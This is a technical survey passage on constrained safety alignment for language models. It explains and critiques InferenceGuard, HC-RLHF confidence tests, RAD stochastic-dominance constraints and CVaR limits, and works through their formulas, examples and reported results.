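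With a budget of 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget, as did 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through safety training. The ideal policy would never exceed the budget, but in practice the critic can be wrong, and a short search can miss a safe continuation.

The safety rate also depends on the scale of the cost. Ji and colleagues scored responses with the cost model of Dai and colleagues, which places the safety boundary at zero, so a budget of 10 is a looser standard. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so it does not cover this model's negative costs unless the system sets them to zero.

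Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with other ways of steering generation that used a fixed weight on cost. Those methods often had a reasonable mean cost, but none kept every response within its limit. They also lost reward by making already safe responses even safer. With Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard had the highest mean reward, so the stricter limit did not reduce helpfulness in that comparison.

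Tracking the budget works on any prompt because it happens while the model responds. LARA, Chittepu and colleagues' method, also applies its weight during generation, but that weight controls the mean cost over many prompts. InferenceGuard needs extra generation for every response, and its limit holds only if the search finds a response within budget. A developer could return a fixed refusal whenever the search fails. Every response would then be within its budget according to the cost model, and the number of refusals would measure the lost helpfulness. Ji and colleagues did not test this, and they leave jailbreaks to future work.

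## Can the risk of missing the request be bounded?

A test on held-out prompts gives only an estimate of a model's mean safety score, and the true mean may be lower. A developer can allow for this by aiming above the threshold on purpose. For a threshold b̄, a one-sided test accepts the model if

$$\hat m - z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \;\ge\; \bar b$$

Here m̂ is the measured mean, s is the standard deviation of the n test scores, and z depends on the accepted risk δ. For a risk of 5%, z is 1.645. With 1,000 scores and a standard deviation of 15, the measured mean must be at least 0.78 points above the threshold. Cutting this slack to a quarter, about 0.2 points, takes sixteen times as many scores, because the slack is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

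The training target must be more than 0.78 points above the threshold, because a model whose true mean is 0.78 points above it passes the test only half the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true mean about 1.56 points above the threshold.

The slack also reduces helpfulness. In the MoCAN results, λ was 1.13 at a predicted improvement of 4.24 and would be about 1.7 if the predicted improvement were 0.78 points higher. The ideal policy's reward minus KL penalty would therefore fall by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

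### Training against a pessimistic limit

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds this slack into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework for designing algorithms, which keeps the probability of breaking a user's constraint at or below a chosen level. HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside for a final safety test and trains on the rest.

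During training, the limit τ applies to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the mean cost:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat S[C] \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{n-1}}{\sqrt n}$$

Ê and Ŝ are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs, B is the batch size and n is the size of the safety set. The t values come from Student's t-distribution at confidence 1 − δ. The researchers included the factors 4 and 2, which they chose by experiment, because training checks many versions of the model against the limit and some look safe by chance.

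The resulting slack is large. The researchers set δ to 0.1 and n to 4,000, and each of four processors handled 32 responses per step. If B is the total of 128 responses, K is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 15, the training target would then be a mean cost 7.4 points below the limit, although the final test requires a gap of only 0.3 points.

The standard deviation also changes which responses training favours. If the mean cost is m and the standard deviation is S, the penalty on a response with cost C is proportional to

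$$C + \frac{K}{2S}(C-m)^2$$

apart from a constant. The squared term penalises unusual costs in both directions. With K = 0.5, a response more than two standard deviations safer than the mean gets a larger penalty if it becomes safer still.

### The safety test and what it proves

After training, the model answers the prompts in the safety set, and HC-RLHF computes an upper bound on the mean cost. If the bound is at most τ, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. The theorem states that

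$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where π is the returned model and "No Solution Found" counts as a success. The proof is short. The method fails only if it returns a model whose true mean cost is above τ. The upper bound must then be below the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ.

This probability covers the whole procedure, including runs that return nothing. It does not mean that a returned model has a 90% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose training always produces a model slightly over the limit. The test would accept nearly 10% of these models, and every accepted model would break the limit, yet the theorem would still hold. If the developer retrained after each rejection and used a new safety set each time, the chance of accepting one within ten attempts would be up to 65%.

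The t-test assumes that the scores are independent and that their sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume normality, but it requires scores with known limits. For 1,000 scores between −40 and 40 and a risk of 5%, the slack is 3.1 points with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 0.78 with the t-test.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares this kind of high-probability guarantee with methods that control expected risk. It concludes that neither is always stronger, but high-probability bounds are more conservative and protect against worst-case outcomes. Its own method controls expected risk by rejecting some of a model's responses during generation, so it can make an unsafe model usable, whereas HC-RLHF can only accept or reject the model it has trained.

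The HC-RLHF guarantee still covers only the average cost. In the earlier example, the model's responses have cost scores of −10 on 90% of prompts and +40 on the rest, which gives a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. With 1,000 test scores, the upper bound on the mean is about −4.2, so the model passes a limit of zero even though one prompt in ten gets a severely unsafe response.

This model would fail the pessimistic training limit, because −5 + 0.5 × 15 is above zero. But the limit gives little protection in general, since with K = 0.5 a model can pass even when nearly 80% of its responses are unsafe.

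A developer could apply the same kind of test to the share of unsafe responses. If a model gives no unsafe response to 299 randomly chosen prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the share is below 1%.

### Results for HC-RLHF

The researchers measured the failure rate in 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, each using 1,000 resampled training examples. They set the limit to zero and permitted a failure rate of 10%. Every model passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. The trials show that pessimistic training worked, but they don't show whether the test catches unsafe models, because there were none to catch.

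With Llama-3.2-3B, they tried five limits on the mean cost, training one model per method for each.

| Limit on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

These results do not include the mean costs, so they do not show how far each HC-RLHF model overshot.

The deliberate overshoot did not produce a measurable loss of helpfulness. When both methods gave a safe response, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's 70.2% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4o-mini also compared responses to 100 test prompts:

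| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With only 100 prompts, chance could explain the two differences in harmlessness.

More slack should not make an ideal policy more helpful, so the gain probably comes from another difference. HC-RLHF used REINFORCE with two responses per prompt, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than the PPO used in Safe RLHF. Training with REINFORCE and K = 0 would show how much the slack reduces helpfulness, but the researchers do not report this comparison.

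### Stochastic dominance

A limit can also apply to the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which uses first-order stochastic dominance. A new model's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's if, for every level c,

$$P(C_{\pi} > c) \;\le\; P(C_{\mathrm{ref}} > c)$$

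In other words, the new model is never more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. If we sort each model's responses from safest to least safe, the new model's cost at each position must be no higher than the reference model's. These sorted costs are the quantiles.

For example, suppose the reference model's responses cost −5 or +5 with equal probability. Models A and B both lower the mean cost from 0 to −5:

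| Position, from safest to least safe | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | −5 | −10 | −8 |
| 50–75% | +5 | −10 | −8 |
| 75–90% | +5 | −10 | +4 |
| 90–100% | +5 | +40 | +4 |

A limit on the average can't distinguish model A from model B. Dominance rules out A, because its worst 10% of responses have a safety cost of 40 and the reference model never exceeds 5. B satisfies dominance because, when each model's responses are ranked by safety cost, B is safer than the reference at every rank. But a quarter of B's responses are still unsafe, which dominance allows because it only requires a model to be no worse than the reference.

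### The constraint that RAD trains

RAD does not enforce dominance directly. It adds up the gaps at the positions where the new model is safer and requires the total to be at least κ:

$$\int_0^1 \max\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Q(q) is the cost at position q. The constraint ignores the gaps where the new model is less safe. Model A has gains of 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 8.5 and a loss of 0.1 × 35 = 3.5, while Model B has gains of 5 and no loss. With κ = 6, the constraint would accept A and reject B, the opposite of what dominance requires.

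The fall in mean cost equals the gains minus the losses, so the constraint guarantees a fall of κ only if the losses are zero. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and report that the losses typically approach zero as training converges. When they do, the unweighted constraint is the same as requesting a margin of κ on mean cost.

RAD can also weight the gap at each position so that improvements among the least safe responses count for more. The weighted gains minus the weighted losses then equal the fall in a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the sorted costs.

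### Conditional value at risk

One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of a chosen share of the worst responses. When the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As the share approaches zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the single worst response. A limit on CVaR therefore lies between a limit on the average and a limit on each response. Model A's CVaR is −5 for all responses, 0 for the worst 50%, 15 for the worst 20% and 40 for the worst 10%.

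The following formula makes CVaR easier to use in training:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C-\eta,\,0\}\big]\right\}$$

The best η is the value at risk, which is the cost where the worst share begins. For model A with a = 20%, η = −10 gives a CVaR of −10 + 5 × (0.1 × 50) = 15. Setting η = 0 turns the expectation into RePO's mean rectified cost, so CVaR is never higher than that mean divided by a.

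Limiting CVaR at 10% to zero means that fewer than 10% of responses can be unsafe, because otherwise the worst 10% would all have costs above zero. But CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean. If costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, a 95% bound from 1,000 scores needs about 1.5 points of slack for CVaR at 10%, nearly twice as much as for the mean.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model for a range of values of a, so users can choose how cautious it is without retraining. Each training step draws prompts and values of a, samples responses, and updates both the model and a small network that predicts η. The method maximises reward minus a KL penalty, averaged over each prompt's worst responses. It has no requested safety threshold, so it makes bad outcomes less likely but does not bound the risk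 of missing a request.

Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of failures directly. In their experiments, the loss on a known safe response may rise by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of safety examples. Counting failures gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a smoother function that is never smaller than the count. With their settings, this means the average of max{rise, 0} must be at most 0.005, which guarantees the 5% limit on the examples used.

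This substitute is also deliberately stricter than necessary. If the loss rose by 0.06 on every example, none would fail, but the model would still violate the training limit. They also suggest adding a buffer, because each training step estimates the constraint from a small batch.

### How RAD trains and what it achieves

To train RAD, Chittepu and colleagues score responses from the current and reference models and sort the costs. They compute the gains defined above as an optimal transport problem, pairing each cost x from the current model with a cost y from the reference model to minimize the total of max{y − x, 0}. A small smoothing term makes the result differentiable, and the Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the table of pairings.

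The result gives each response a bonus for low cost, which training adds to the response's reward with weight λ. Positions where the new model is already worse than the reference add almost nothing to the bonus. The feedback rule from earlier sections adjusts λ.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and compared it with Safe RLHF at a mean cost limit of −10. The two requests are nearly equal because the reference model's mean cost was about zero. The table gives averages over three training runs. HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses to them.

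| Training | Safe by cost model | HarmBench: safer than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weight near the 90th percentile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
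| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Two of the seven versions of RAD gave fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently gives more than the baselines. The version with equal weights did no better than a limit on the average, as expected if its losses were close to zero. The improvement appears mainly in versions that give more weight to the least safe responses.

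The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst 10% of responses. According to the reward model, the CVaR, linear and 90th-percentile versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four were about as helpful. Like HC-RLHF, RAD used REINFORCE instead of PPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

### Guarantees without testing the trained model

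HC-RLHF checks the trained model, but only with the learned cost model. Latham and Moharrami prove a guarantee about the true safety score, using a fixed set of logged human comparisons. Their analysis gives a radius ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned score of every response is within ε of its true score.

If the search for λ uses the original threshold, the true mean can fall short by at most ε plus an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. A conservative version raises the threshold by ε and finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval. It always returns the safer end, so the true mean meets the original threshold whenever the radius holds.

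In the earlier example with two responses, if ε is 0.1, a request of 0.5 becomes 0.6, which lowers the best value of reward minus KL penalty by 0.16. A request of 0.95 becomes 1.05, above the ceiling of 1, so the algorithm returns no policy even though one that meets the original request exists.

The radius shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it can start out very large. Its formula assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, and it contains a factor of roughly e^(2B), where B limits the size of the weights. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment with PKU-SafeRLHF, the size of the fitted weights was about 116, which makes the factor larger than 10^100. This form of the radius would then be capped at its maximum of 2B, or 232 points, while the requested improvement was only 0.24. The experiment used the ordinary search with adjustable step sizes,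 so it did not test the conservative guarantee.

LARA, which applies λ while a frozen model generates responses, has a similar problem. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in λ that shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses per prompt grow. But for scores between −1 and 1, λ up to 1 and β = 0.1, the theorem applies only with more than 10^67 responses per prompt. It therefore doesn't cover the 20 they used, though 20 may be enough in practice. They also give no theoretical analysis of their cautious choice of λ, the 97.5th percentile.

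### Assumptions about the score and the prompts

More test data cannot correct errors in the learned score. If a cost model underestimates the true mean cost by one point, a language model that passes by 0.78 points can still have a true mean cost above the limit.

HC-RLHF and RAD also trained their cost models only on rankings, without the labels that set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. HC-RLHF's limit of zero therefore isn't tied to what people consider safe. Rankings also leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's costs. RAD compares two models, so this constant cancels when one model's mean cost is subtracted from the other's, but it may not cancel when the costs are sorted across prompts before being compared.

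Latham and Moharrami's guarantee covers errors in the learned score, provided their linear model is correct and the logged comparisons cover the relevant features. It also assumes that the developer knows the distribution of prompts and can compute averages under the policy exactly. Computing exact averages is possible with a short list of candidate responses but not with free text.

The required slack also depends on the number of independent test scores. If a developer collects two responses to each of 500 prompts and both responses to a prompt always get the same score, the test has 500 independent scores instead of 1,000, and the required slack rises from 0.78 to 1.10 points.

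All these guarantees also depend on which prompts users send. Suppose a model's mean cost is −8 on ordinary prompts and +10 on adversarial ones. If 10% of test prompts are adversarial, the mean is −6.2, well below a limit of zero. If more than 44% of users' prompts are adversarial, its mean cost exceeds the limit.
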